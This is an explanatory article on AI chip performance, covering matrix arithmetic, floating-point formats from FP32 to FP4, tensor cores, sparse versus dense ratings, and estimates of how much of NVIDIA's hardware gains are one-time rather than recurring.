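# Lower numerical precision, tensor cores and memory bandwidth as one-time sources of AI hardware gains

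## How an AI chip works and how its speed is counted

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind language models and image generators. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally developed for video games and are made mainly by the American company NVIDIA. Between 2012 and 2026, the speed of AI chips grew far faster than that of transistors, the microscopic switches they consist of. Most of the difference came from changes in design: engineers stored each number in fewer bits, added circuits that multiply whole matrices in one instruction, and moved data faster between memory, chips and racks. Some of these changes may have a limit, since a format that already uses only four bits per number has few left to remove. Judging how much room remains requires knowing what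 operations a chip performs and what a rating such as "50 petaflops" counts.

### Multiplying matrices

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in large grids, or matrices. To process a sentence or a picture, the chip turns it into numbers and multiplies these by one matrix of weights after another, with some lighter arithmetic in between. Jacob Austin and colleagues call a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications" in *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of the Google DeepMind online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. For Llama 70B, a language model with about 70 billion weights, *Inference Arithmetic* estimates that the matrix multiplications take roughly 8,000 times as many operations as the lighter steps. The lighter steps run on slower circuits, however, so they can still cause delays.

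A small product shows what the chip has to do:

```
| 2  1  0 |     | 1  4 |     |  4  8 |
| 1  3  2 |  ×  | 2  0 |  =  | 13  6 |
                | 3  1 |
```

In this example, the left-hand matrix holds the weights. The top-left result comes from multiplying the numbers in its first row by those in the first column of the other matrix, pair by pair, and adding the products, which gives 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×3 = 4. The 13 below it comes from the second row and the same column, 1×1 + 3×2 + 2×3. Each of the four results needs three multiplications, and the chip adds each product to a running total, so there are 12 multiply-adds. A multiply-add counts as two operations by convention, so the whole matrix multiplication takes 24 operations.

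NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the general rule that multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes 2×M×N×K operations. This counts the first addition in each sum, which only adds to zero. Without those additions, the example needs 20 operations. Austin and colleagues note the discrepancy but ignore it, because it is negligible when rows are thousands of numbers long.

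A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each weight takes part in one multiply-add per token, so the model performs two operations per weight per token. *Inference Arithmetic* calculates that a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes about 142 trillion operations with Llama's 69.35 billion weights, not counting those for attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another.

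### How a chip stores a number

The chip stores each number as a fixed-length row of bits, and the number format determines what each bit means. Floating-point formats, the ones with "FP" in their names, work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent gives the power of two, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, give the digits.

The number 0.1 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. A floating-point format uses exponent bits to store the −4 and mantissa bits to store the 1.6 approximately. FP32, the 32-bit format that was long the standard, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, while FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits.

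| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value the chip actually holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | 01111011 | 10011001100110011001101 | 0.1000000015 |
| FP16 | 0 | 01011 | 1001100110 | 0.0999755859 |

The exponent field stores −4 plus a fixed offset, 127 in FP32 and 15 in FP16, so the exponent doesn't need its own sign. The mantissa stores only the 0.6, because the leading 1 is always there. Neither format can store 0.1 exactly, since one tenth never terminates in binary, just as one third never terminates in decimal. The error is about one part in 67 million in FP32 and one part in 4,096 in FP16. FP16's shorter exponent also limits its range to a maximum of 65,504, compared with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for FP32.

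Scientific simulation often uses the longer FP64. AI has gone the other way, through a series of shorter formats:

- TF32 is NVIDIA's 19-bit format, with the exponent of FP32 and a mantissa as short as that of FP16.
- BF16 is Google's 16-bit format, which keeps the exponent of FP32 and cuts the mantissa to 7 bits; GPUOpen's *AMD matrix cores* lists it for training "with fewer convergence issues".
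- INT8 holds whole numbers from −128 to 127 and serves mainly to run models after training.
- FP8 comes in two versions, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits or with 5 and 2.
- FP6 saves two more bits of storage, though NVIDIA rates its current chips at the same speed for FP6 as for FP8.
- FP4 has a sign, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which allows 16 bit patterns in all.
- MXFP4 and NVFP4 are FP4 with block scaling, meaning that a small group of values shares one stored scale factor.

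### The parts of an accelerator

NVIDIA's current flagship, the Rubin GPU, is a representative AI chip. It has 336 billion transistors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A process, or node, is a generation of chip manufacturing, and it determines how small and efficient the transistors are. The "3 nm" is now only a label for the generation, though such figures once referred to something measurable on the chip. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces the company's data-centre chips from 90 nm to custom versions of recent TSMC processes. It also describes how the equipment that prints patterns on silicon limits the size of each piece, or die. NVIDIA reached that limit and now joins two dies into one GPU.

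NVIDIA's Rubin GPU does its arithmetic in 224 blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each block contains ordinary arithmetic cores, which work on individual numbers, and four matrix units (which NVIDIA calls tensor cores), which multiply small matrices in one instruction. *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* lists 896 tensor cores on the chip.

On-chip memory sits close to the arithmetic units and is very fast but very small. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses the example of the A100, the company's main AI chip of 2020, which had 40 megabytes of shared on-chip cache and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), two thousand times as much. HBM consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, joined to it by a very wide connection. The weights of a large model fit only in HBM, so the chip has to move them to the arithmetic units every time it uses them.

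Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. NVIDIA's data sheet for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 such GPUs, lists the memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second for each GPU. Links to the other GPUs in the rack are slower, at 3 terabytes per second, and the network to other racks is slower still, at 0.45 terabytes per second.

NVIDIA recently revised the first two of these speeds. In July 2026 it still listed them as 22 and 3.6 terabytes per second. Amir (2026) reported the change at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* compared the old and new figures and found the arithmetic ratings unchanged, so the chip's petaflops figures do not reflect the revision.

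### Training, reading a prompt and decode

A chip does three kinds of work for a language model, called training, prefill and decode. In training, large batches of text pass forward through the network, and the chip then works backwards through the same layers to find how each weight should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token and the backward pass about four, so the usual estimate for training is six. Once the model is in use, the chip starts with prefill, when it reads the user's prompt. It can process all the prompt's tokens together because they are already known. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

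Suppose each column of the right-hand matrix in the small product above is one token. With two tokens, the chip fetches six weights and performs 24 operations. With one token, it performs only 12 operations but still has to fetch all six weights. Decode for a single user is this one-column case with billions of weights. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, likewise explains that training and prompt reading use each fetched weight many times, while decode hardly reuses it and so runs at the speed of the memory. Serving many users together adds columns that share the same weights, but each user also brings a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens (the KV cache) that the others can't share.

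Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains how the two phases affect what a user notices. The wait before the first word depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates, and the pace of the words after that depends mostly on how fast it can load data.

### Peak throughput and utilisation

Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip could do in a given format if it never had to wait for data. It comes from multiplication on paper; no one has to run a program to obtain it. NVIDIA's performance guide goes through the steps for the A100, which has 108 streaming multiprocessors and a clock that ticks 1.41 billion times a second. In FP16 each multiprocessor completes 1,024 multiply-adds per tick, so:

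1,024 × 2 × 108 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second

This is usually written as 312 TFLOPS, for tera (trillion) floating-point operations per second. A thousand TFLOPS make one PFLOPS, or petaflops. Only more multiply-adds per tick, more multiprocessors, or a faster clock can raise the product. In TF32, which uses more bits, the A100 does half as many multiply-adds per tick, so its peak falls to 156 TFLOPS.

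Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. Rubin's FP16 peak is 4 PFLOPS, so the 142 trillion operations of the Llama prompt would take about 36 milliseconds at full utilisation and 71 at half. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave a range of 20 to 70% for training, against 5 to 20% for common supercomputing workloads. The training range dates back to 2022, and the gap between its ends is at least as large as the improvement from one chip generation to the next. *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin et al.) puts the usual limit under good conditions at 80–85% of the claimed peak for NVIDIA's H100 and B200, and at about 95% for Google's own accelerators, the TPUs.

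Some of the loss comes from how a GPU divides its work. It cuts a large product into tiles and assigns one to each multiprocessor. In an example from NVIDIA's matrix guide, a product 1,536 columns wide makes exactly 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor of the A100. A product eight columns wider makes 117 tiles. The nine extra tiles need a second round, which leaves 99 multiprocessors idle, so the job takes about twice as long for half a per cent more work.

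### Dense and sparse ratings

Since 2020, NVIDIA's matrix units have been able to skip some multiplications by zero, provided that at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The chip then does half the multiplications for the same matrix product, and NVIDIA rates it at twice the speed. This sparse rating assumes the required zeros are there, while a dense rating counts performance with all values present.

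Most networks do not have half their weights at zero unless someone sets them to zero, so the dense figure is the safer guide to ordinary work, though it is often less prominent. For the H100, NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS in BF16, with an asterisk for "with sparsity", while the dense figure is about 990.

NVIDIA's own pages are sometimes inconsistent about whether a figure is dense or sparse. For a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the generation before Rubin, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 page lists 720 PFLOPS in FP8, and a footnote marks the figure as sparse. The page for the DGX GB300, which has the same 72 GPUs, lists the same 720 PFLOPS but labels it "Without sparsity". The second label is probably wrong, because NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* lists 5 PFLOPS dense and 10 sparse for a single chip, and 72 times 10 is 720. The dense figure for the rack should be 360 PFLOPS.

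Sparse ratings are sometimes less than double the dense ones. Blackwell Ultra is rated at 15 PFLOPS dense and 20 sparse in NVFP4, and Rubin at 35 and 50. The meaning of "sparse" has also changed with Rubin. ServeTheHome, reporting from the Hot Chips 2026 conference, describes an "adaptive" version that skips values close to zero as the model runs, and says NVIDIA claims most models need no changes for it. If that holds up in practice, Rubin's 50 PFLOPS will be easier to reach than earlier sparse ratings were.

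### One chip, many headline figures

NVIDIA's data sheet for Rubin therefore lists many different speed ratings. The table compares them with Blackwell Ultra's. The FP64, FP32 and FP16 entries for Blackwell Ultra are the GB300 rack figures divided by 72, with the FP16 figure also halved to remove the speedup from sparsity.

| Rating per GPU | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
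| FP64 | 1.4 TFLOPS | 33 TFLOPS | 24× |
| FP32 | about 80 TFLOPS | 130 TFLOPS | 1.6× |
| FP16/BF16, dense | 2.5 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 1.6× |
| FP8, dense | 5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 3.5× |
| NVFP4, dense | 15 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 2.3× |
| NVFP4, sparse | 20 PFLOPS | 50 PFLOPS | 2.5× |

Rubin's highest speed rating is about 1,500 times its lowest. Using fewer bits explains only part of this difference, because the designers also decide how much circuitry each format gets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists Rubin at 250 trillion operations per second in INT8, one seventieth of its FP8 rate, although both formats use eight bits. The 24-fold jump in FP64 speed has a similar explanation, because NVIDIA had left very little FP64 circuitry in Blackwell Ultra.

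The question "how much faster is the new chip?" thus has several correct answers, and it is easy to get an incorrect one by comparing numbers from different rows. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares 15 PFLOPS in NVFP4 with 2 PFLOPS in FP8, because the H100 has no FP4 mode. In FP8, Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast, using two dies where the H100 used one. Tom's Hardware's article on the Vera Rubin POD credits Rubin with a fivefold improvement over the original Blackwell, but this divides Rubin's sparse figure of 50 PFLOPS by Blackwell's dense figure of 10. With sparse figures for both chips, the improvement is 2.5 times.

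Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same complaint about "Huang's law", the claim, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, that AI chips improve far faster than Moore's law would predict. The claim mixes speeds in FP16, FP8 and FP4, which they find nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. A user whose model works just as well in FP4 may not care, because they get the extra speed. But the mixing matters a great deal for a forecast, because the figures already include the one-time gain from moving from eight bits to four.

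## One-time and recurring gains, and how much each contributed

Halving the bits per number makes a chip faster once. To repeat the gain, designers have to halve the bits again, and a four-bit format can be halved only twice before a single bit is left. Each reduction in transistor size also makes a chip faster only once, but manufacturers have kept shrinking transistors for decades. The two kinds of improvement look alike in a chart of past performance, so forecasters have to separate them first.

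### What counts as a one-time gain

It helps to treat a chip's speed as a product of factors, one for each source of improvement:

speed = formats × matrix units × transistors × power × …

A one-time gain comes from a mechanism that can multiply performance only up to an inherent limit. Once hardware reaches that limit, later chips keep the speedup, but the mechanism no longer adds to the growth rate. A recurring gain comes from a mechanism that engineers can apply again in later generations, as they have done with successive process nodes.

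The ceiling also limits a factor's average contribution over a long period. A factor that stops at a fourfold gain adds 41% a year if the gain arrives over four years, because 1.41⁴ is about 4. The same gain averages 12% a year over twelve years and 3.5% over forty.

Suppose a chip maker has three such fourfold gains back to back, each taking four years.

| End of year | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
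| Gain A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Speed (A × B × C) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 64 |
| Annual growth since the previous column | – | 41% | 41% | 41% | 0% |

A forecaster who had only the speeds up to year 12 would see steady exponential growth, with no sign that it was about to stop, and would expect a speed of 256 in year 16. The actual speed is 64. Real gains overlap and differ in size, so a real slowdown would probably be more gradual.

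The trend could also continue if the engineers had a fourth gain ready by year 12. NVIDIA describes its own progress in roughly these terms. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on the company's blog, reports chief scientist Bill Dally's view that every new processor now needs newly invented ingredients, whereas an earlier generation of engineers could rely on the physics of smaller transistors. Growth of that kind depends on new ideas, and a chart of past gains is weak evidence about how many more will come.

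### Cases that are hard to classify

Blackwell, NVIDIA's 2024 generation, was the first in which the company sold two of the largest dies it could make as one GPU. Dally (2026), in a talk at the National University of Singapore for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, said that NVIDIA "kind of cheated a little bit" by doing this. A package could in principle hold four or eight dies, so adding dies looks like a recurring gain in speed per GPU, but it hardly improves speed per square millimetre of silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that several NVIDIA boards from 2012 to 2015 already carried two or more dies, but a fairly slow switch connected them. Blackwell's dies are connected by a link of 10 terabytes per second, which is fast enough for the pair to work as one chip.

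Making a single die larger was clearly a one-time gain, of about 1.45 times. The main chip measured 561 square millimetres in 2012 and 814 in 2022. The gain is over because 814 is close to the largest size that the printing equipment allows.

The switch to HBM was a one-time gain, while later generations of HBM have so far been a recurring one. Before 2016, NVIDIA's data-centre chips used GDDR, the memory in ordinary graphics cards. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the best GDDR chip of the last generation before the switch moved 333 gigabytes per second, and the first HBM chip moved 732. NVIDIA credits the third generation of HBM, used on the H100 in 2022, with nearly twice the bandwidth of the generation before. Since 2016, HBM bandwidth per chip has grown by about 27% a year, compared with roughly 13% for GDDR.

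Like adding a second die, raising a chip's power budget is a gain that can be repeated. NVIDIA's top data-centre chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and the design allows further increases as long as someone can supply the electricity and remove the heat. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply gains nothing, however, because it can run fewer of the chips that draw more power. Whether a gain recurs, and whether it is a gain at all, therefore depends on the measure used. Extra dies and extra watts raise speed per chip but do little for speed per watt or per dollar.

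### Dally's split of NVIDIA's gains

The best-known attempt to apportion the gains is Dally (2023), *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a keynote at the Hot Chips conference. Dally compared the peak throughput of the K20X, from 2012, with that of the H100, from 2022. The K20X could do 3.94 trillion operations per second in FP32, and the H100 could do 4,000 trillion in eight-bit formats with sparsity, about a thousand times as many. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing processes and 2 to sparsity. A complex instruction performs many multiply-adds at once, and the matrix unit is the most developed form of this approach.

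*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip rated at 20,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 with sparsity. This brought the total gain to 5,000-fold over twelve years. The factor for number formats doubled to 32, the factor for manufacturing process rose to 3, and the second die added a new factor of 2.

Each row of the table removes one more source, starting with the largest. The last column shows how fast peak throughput would have grown if that row's source and all those above it had stayed at their 2012 levels, with everything else unchanged.

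| Source | 2012–2022 | 2012–2024 | Growth per year from this source alone | Growth per year that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 1,000× | 5,000× | – | 103% |
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 33% | 52% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 23% | 23% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 6% | 16% |
| Second die | – | 2× | 6% | 10% |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× | 10% | 0% |

(The factors for 2012–2024 multiply to 4,800, which Dally rounds to 5,000.)

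By this calculation, better manufacturing alone would have improved the chips by 10% a year from 2012 to 2024, a doubling about every seven and a half years. The drop from 103% to 52% overstates the contribution of number formats, because the size of each drop depends on the order in which the factors are removed. The factors multiply, so their logarithms give a fairer comparison. By that measure, number formats supplied 41% of the growth, complex instructions 30%, the manufacturing process 13%, and sparsity and the second die 8% each.

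The two versions of the split also show what happens when one-time gains run out. Complex instructions and sparsity had raised performance in earlier years, but their factors stayed at 12.5 and 2 between the H100 and the B200, so they added nothing to growth over those two years. The fivefold increase in throughput came almost entirely from the move to four-bit precision and the second die. Without them, throughput would have risen by about a quarter.

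These are a company scientist's rounded estimates, and they omit an important factor, the increase in power. In the 2024 slides, the chips' efficiency, meaning operations per unit of energy, also rises 1,250-fold. Speed is efficiency multiplied by power, so a 5,000-fold gain in speed implies four times the power, which Dally does not list as a source. A fourfold increase over twelve years is 12% a year, slightly more than the whole contribution of process. The estimates are also somewhat inconsistent. Formats, complex instructions, process and sparsity all save energy, and their factors multiply to 2,400, nearly double the stated gain in efficiency, so at least one of them probably overstates the energy saved.

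### Why the split is not unique

Dally's factor of 2.5 for process is much smaller than the growth in transistor counts. The K20X's chip, GK110, had 7.1 billion transistors according to *Inside Kepler*, a presentation by NVIDIA engineers Nyland and Jones (2012). The H100 has over 80 billion by NVIDIA's count, eleven times as many. Part of the increase comes from the larger die. Dividing the counts by the die areas in Guru3D's *Kepler GK110 Revision B Graphics Architecture* and in *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* gives about 12.7 million transistors per square millimetre for GK110 and 98 million for the H100, so density rose 7.8 times.

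Dally got a much lower figure because he used performance per watt to measure what process had contributed, as he explained in the Singapore talk. He also said that the spacing of a chip's finest wires, which he considers the dimension that matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes. That agrees well with the transistor counts, since shrinking everything by a factor of 2.8 in both length and width fits 7.8 times as many transistors into the same area. The shrink reduced the energy per operation by a much smaller factor.

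The choice between the two measures matters because the matrix units needed the space that smaller transistors freed. On the 28 nm process of 2012, the H100's 80 billion transistors would have covered about 6,300 square millimetres, almost eight times the area of its die. Designers could have put some matrix units on a 28 nm chip, but far fewer than the H100 has, so a split that credits the whole gain to the instruction leaves out the contribution of smaller transistors.

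Designers can also use spare area to save energy, so even performance per watt does not separate design gains from process gains. The K20X, for example, used many more cores than the previous generation, at about half the clock speed. HPCwire (2012) quotes NVIDIA's white paper on the chip, which describes a decision to favour power "even at the expense of some added area cost". By Nyland and Jones's figures, the logic took up 1.8 times the area but drew 0.9 times the power, and the power for distributing the clock signal fell by half. According to HPCwire, the move to 28 nm made the higher core count possible, so one could reasonably credit the saving to either design or process.

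The ratings of the two chips allow a quite different split of the same thousandfold gain. In Epoch AI's hardware data, the H100 reaches 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32, without its matrix units. That is 17 times the K20X's figure in the same format. Going from there to eight-bit matrix units with sparsity multiplies the speed by another 59, and 17 × 59 is about 1,000. (Epoch AI presents the 59 simply as the advantage of INT8 over FP32, but the INT8 rating in its own table is only 30 times the FP32 one. The higher number fits the sparse rating.)

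| Split of the thousandfold gain, K20X to H100 | Formats, matrix units and sparsity | Everything else | Everything else, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's factors | 400× | 2.5× | 10% |
| Ratings in ordinary FP32 first | 59× | 17× | 33% |

The factor of 17 includes much more than improvements in the manufacturing process. The H100 has 6.3 times as many ordinary cores as the K20X, runs them at 2.7 times the clock speed, and draws about three times the power. These are still real improvements that did not need shorter numbers or matrix units. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 59 is 59% of a thousandfold gain, while Dally's 400 is 87%. Across many chips, Epoch AI estimates that the new formats and matrix units account for "about half" of the improvement since their introduction, which is closer to the lower figure.

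The gains from formats and matrix units are just as hard to separate. In the Singapore talk, Dally estimated that each halving of the bits saves about a factor of 4, which would give 64 for the three halvings from FP32 to FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that peak throughput on a given chip usually only doubles when the bits halve, which would give 8. Dally's figure of 32 for formats lies between the two. If formats had contributed only a factor of 8, the remaining factor of 4 would belong to other sources, and growth without formats would have been 70% a year instead of 52%.

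The one-time gains still have limits, but the objection changes the estimate of how much growth would remain without them. If Dally's 10% is right, progress without new design ideas would be very slow, but growth could be about 33% if transistors, clock speed and power can keep rising together as they did between the K20X and the H100.

The Rubin GPU of 2026 is a rough check because, like Blackwell, it has two dies and its shortest format has four bits. It has 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200, for which Wccftech lists 208 billion, and its dense FP16 rating is also 1.6 times as high. Over two years that is a gain of 26% a year, well above 10%, though some of it may come from a larger power budget. The dense FP4 rating is 3.5 times as high, which suggests that the designers gave FP4 a larger share of the chip. Gains from this shift are also limited, because a format can use at most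 all of the chip's circuitry.

### Rival estimates of the trend

Dally compared a handful of flagship chips. Other estimates come from trend lines fitted to many chips, and they differ by more than the chips do because they are based on different choices about number formats and matrix units.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Chips | Bits per number | Matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, 2024 version | 138% | 5 NVIDIA generations, 2016–2024 | 16, falling to 4 | Included |
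| Dally | 103% | 8 NVIDIA chips, 2012–2024 | 32, falling to 4 | Included |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 102 NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 16 (32 before 2016) | Included |
| Epoch AI | 36% | Many makers and types, up to 2025 | 16 | Mostly separated |

Huang's law mixes number formats and has more than one version. According to Merritt, *IEEE Spectrum* coined the name and a *Wall Street Journal* column spread it. Merritt applies it to Dally's thousandfold gain in ten years. Del Sozzo and colleagues examine a steeper version from the 2024 Computex trade fair, where NVIDIA claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 to 20,000 TFLOPS. The first figure is the P100's FP16 rating, and the second is the B200's FP4 rating with sparsity. With dense FP16 at both ends, the gain is about 130 times, or 84% a year. That gain still includes the addition of matrix units and a second die.

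Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT keep the format fixed at 16 bits and find growth of 62% a year, or 73% counting sparsity. They combine ordinary cores and matrix units into one series, using whichever is faster, because, they argue, the two share space on the chip and a designer can give up some of one to get more of the other. The combined series describes well what buyers of NVIDIA chips received.

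The 62% annual growth rate is a less reliable guide to the future because it still includes two one-time gains. The first is the introduction of matrix units in 2017. The second is the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which is included because the authors use FP32 ratings for chips from before 2016, which could not do 16-bit arithmetic any faster. They estimate that the two changes together raised FP16 performance by roughly an order of magnitude. A tenfold gain over eighteen years averages 14% a year, and removing it leaves growth of about 43% a year. This correction is rough, because a jump in the middle of the period can raise a fitted growth rate by more than that average.

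Epoch AI finds growth of 36% a year for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which it tracks separately from matrix units. Its sample is also much broader, including consumer graphics cards and products from AMD, Intel, Google and several Chinese companies. Many of these products sold in small numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the broad sample gives rarely used chips too much weight. They attribute the gap between the two results to this weighting and to Epoch's separation of the two series.

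Epoch AI's data does not fully separate ordinary FP16 performance from matrix-unit performance for the newest chips. It lists the B200 at 2,200 TFLOPS in both series, while the H100, which is separated properly, has about 130 in the ordinary series and 990 in the matrix-unit series. Because the ordinary series includes some matrix-unit ratings for recent chips, the 36% figure is probably somewhat too high. In an earlier announcement, Epoch AI put growth in raw operations at only about 20% a year, with number formats and tensor cores adding further gains.

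### Performance per dollar

Prices rose along with speed, so buyers gained less than the ratings suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that launch prices of NVIDIA's data-centre chips grew by about 15% a year, which reduces the annual gain from 62% to 41% per dollar, or 50% with sparsity. The price data are limited because NVIDIA seldom publishes official prices for its best chips, and the researchers had to leave out about a third of their sample.

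Epoch AI's older figure was 30% a year. Its newer estimate, which also heads its *Trends in AI* page as of November 2026, is 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36 to 66%. The two estimates use different methods and cover different periods. The newer one weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, uses constant 2025 dollars, and counts bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the bits per number. The H100 does 990 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8, and both come to about 16,000 trillion bit-operations. Halving the bits per number therefore doesn't raise the count if it only doubles the speed. It does raise the count on the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, because FP4 is three times as fast as FP8 there.

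This estimate is higher than the older ones even though it excludes most of the gain from formats. The growth was very uneven: performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Twelve quarters that contain one big change of generation are a weak basis for a long-term trend. However, a longer comparison on the same page gives a similar rate. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, so it offers 37 times as much per dollar, which over nine years is also about 49% a year. Unlike the period since 2023, these nine years include the introduction of matrix units.

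Prices also reflect profit margins. In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and NVIDIA's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. But Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's margin. If competition forced NVIDIA to charge less, performance per dollar would rise without any improvement in the chips. That gain would also be one-time, because a company can't keep selling below cost.

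## Why arithmetic with fewer bits is cheaper

Shorter number formats are the largest source of improvement in Dally's breakdown, but halving the bits saves different amounts in different parts of a chip. The multiplier shrinks to about a quarter of its size, while the wires and memory that deliver the numbers need half the capacity. The adder that sums the products often stays nearly as large, which is the main reason chips don't become four times as fast with each halving.

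### The multiplier

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit compares their signs, adds their exponents and multiplies their significands. The significand is the mantissa with the implicit leading 1 put back, so it is one bit longer than the mantissa the chip stores. FP4 has one mantissa bit and therefore a two-bit significand. The number 1.5, for example, is 1.1 in binary. Leaving out the binary point, 1.5 × 1.5 looks like this:

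```
       1 1
     × 1 1
     -----
       1 1
     1 1
   -------
   1 0 0 1
```

Restoring the binary point gives 10.01, or 2.25 in decimal. The circuit multiplies every bit of one significand by every bit of the other, so it needs 2 × 2 = 4 one-bit products and some adders to sum them. Significands of 24 bits need 24 × 24 = 576 such products. This is why a multiplier's size grows with the square of the mantissa width, as Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain for Google's TPUs in *BFloat16*.

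| Format | Total bits | Significand bits | One-bit products | Fraction of FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 576 | 1 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 121 | 1/5 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 1/9 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 1/36 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1/144 |

(In names such as E4M3, the digits give the number of exponent and mantissa bits.)

Real circuits follow the rule fairly well. In Dally's slides, an FP32 multiplier on a 45 nm process covers 7,700 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier 1,640, a ratio of 4.7, where the rule predicts 4.8. Wang and Kanwar put a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an FP16 one. Both formats have 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, and exponent bits only go through a small adder. The rule is less accurate for integers. Dally's 32-bit integer multiplier is 12 times as large as the 8-bit one, where the rule predicts 16 times.

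### Energy per operation

Smaller circuits also use less energy because they switch fewer transistors for each operation. The best-known energy figures come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, and Dally combines them with his own figures for area. The energies are in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule.

| Operation (45 nm process) | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
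| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| FP32 addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from off-chip memory | 640 | – |

Current chips use much less energy for all the arithmetic, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute values. An FP32 multiplication takes 3.4 times as much energy as an FP16 one and about 18 times as much as an 8-bit integer one. Reading the operands can take far more energy than multiplying them, since one read from off-chip memory uses as much as 170 FP32 multiplications. Halving the bits reduces the energy used for reads by only about half.

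### Why the rated speed usually only doubles

A matrix product needs an addition for every multiplication, so a chip needs adders as well as multipliers. By Dally's figures, an FP32 multiplier and adder together cover 11,884 square micrometres, while an FP16 pair covers 3,000, about a quarter as much. A chip can therefore fit about four times as many FP16 pairs as FP32 pairs into the same area. For multipliers alone, the ratio is nearly five.

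Matrix units usually multiply short numbers but keep the running total in FP32, because rounding errors could otherwise build up over thousands of additions. An FP16 multiplier with an FP32 adder covers 5,824 square micrometres, about half the area of an FP32 multiplier and adder. Keeping the FP32 adder therefore reduces the area saving from fourfold to twofold, and the adder takes up 72% of the combined area.

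Floating-point addition takes a lot of circuitry because the numbers must first be lined up, as one lines up the decimal points to add 1,200 and 0.35 on paper. This requires shifters, circuits that move a row of bits left or right. In *The Missing 2x*, the blogger michalpitr built a BF16 unit with FP32 addition. Its multiplier needed about 680 logic gates, and its two shifters needed 760. Similarly, *LLM-FP4* (2023) finds that the adder takes the most hardware in low-bit floating-point units, while the multiplier takes the most in integer units.

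Designers can share addition hardware among several products. The A100's matrix units add eight FP16 products and the running total together and round only once, according to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025). But in *MX-like Tensor Core for LLM Inference with NPU Integration*, Zhao, Ao and colleagues (2026) found that the accumulator still took up 39 to 66% of the multiply-add unit in their designs, which sum four products at a time.

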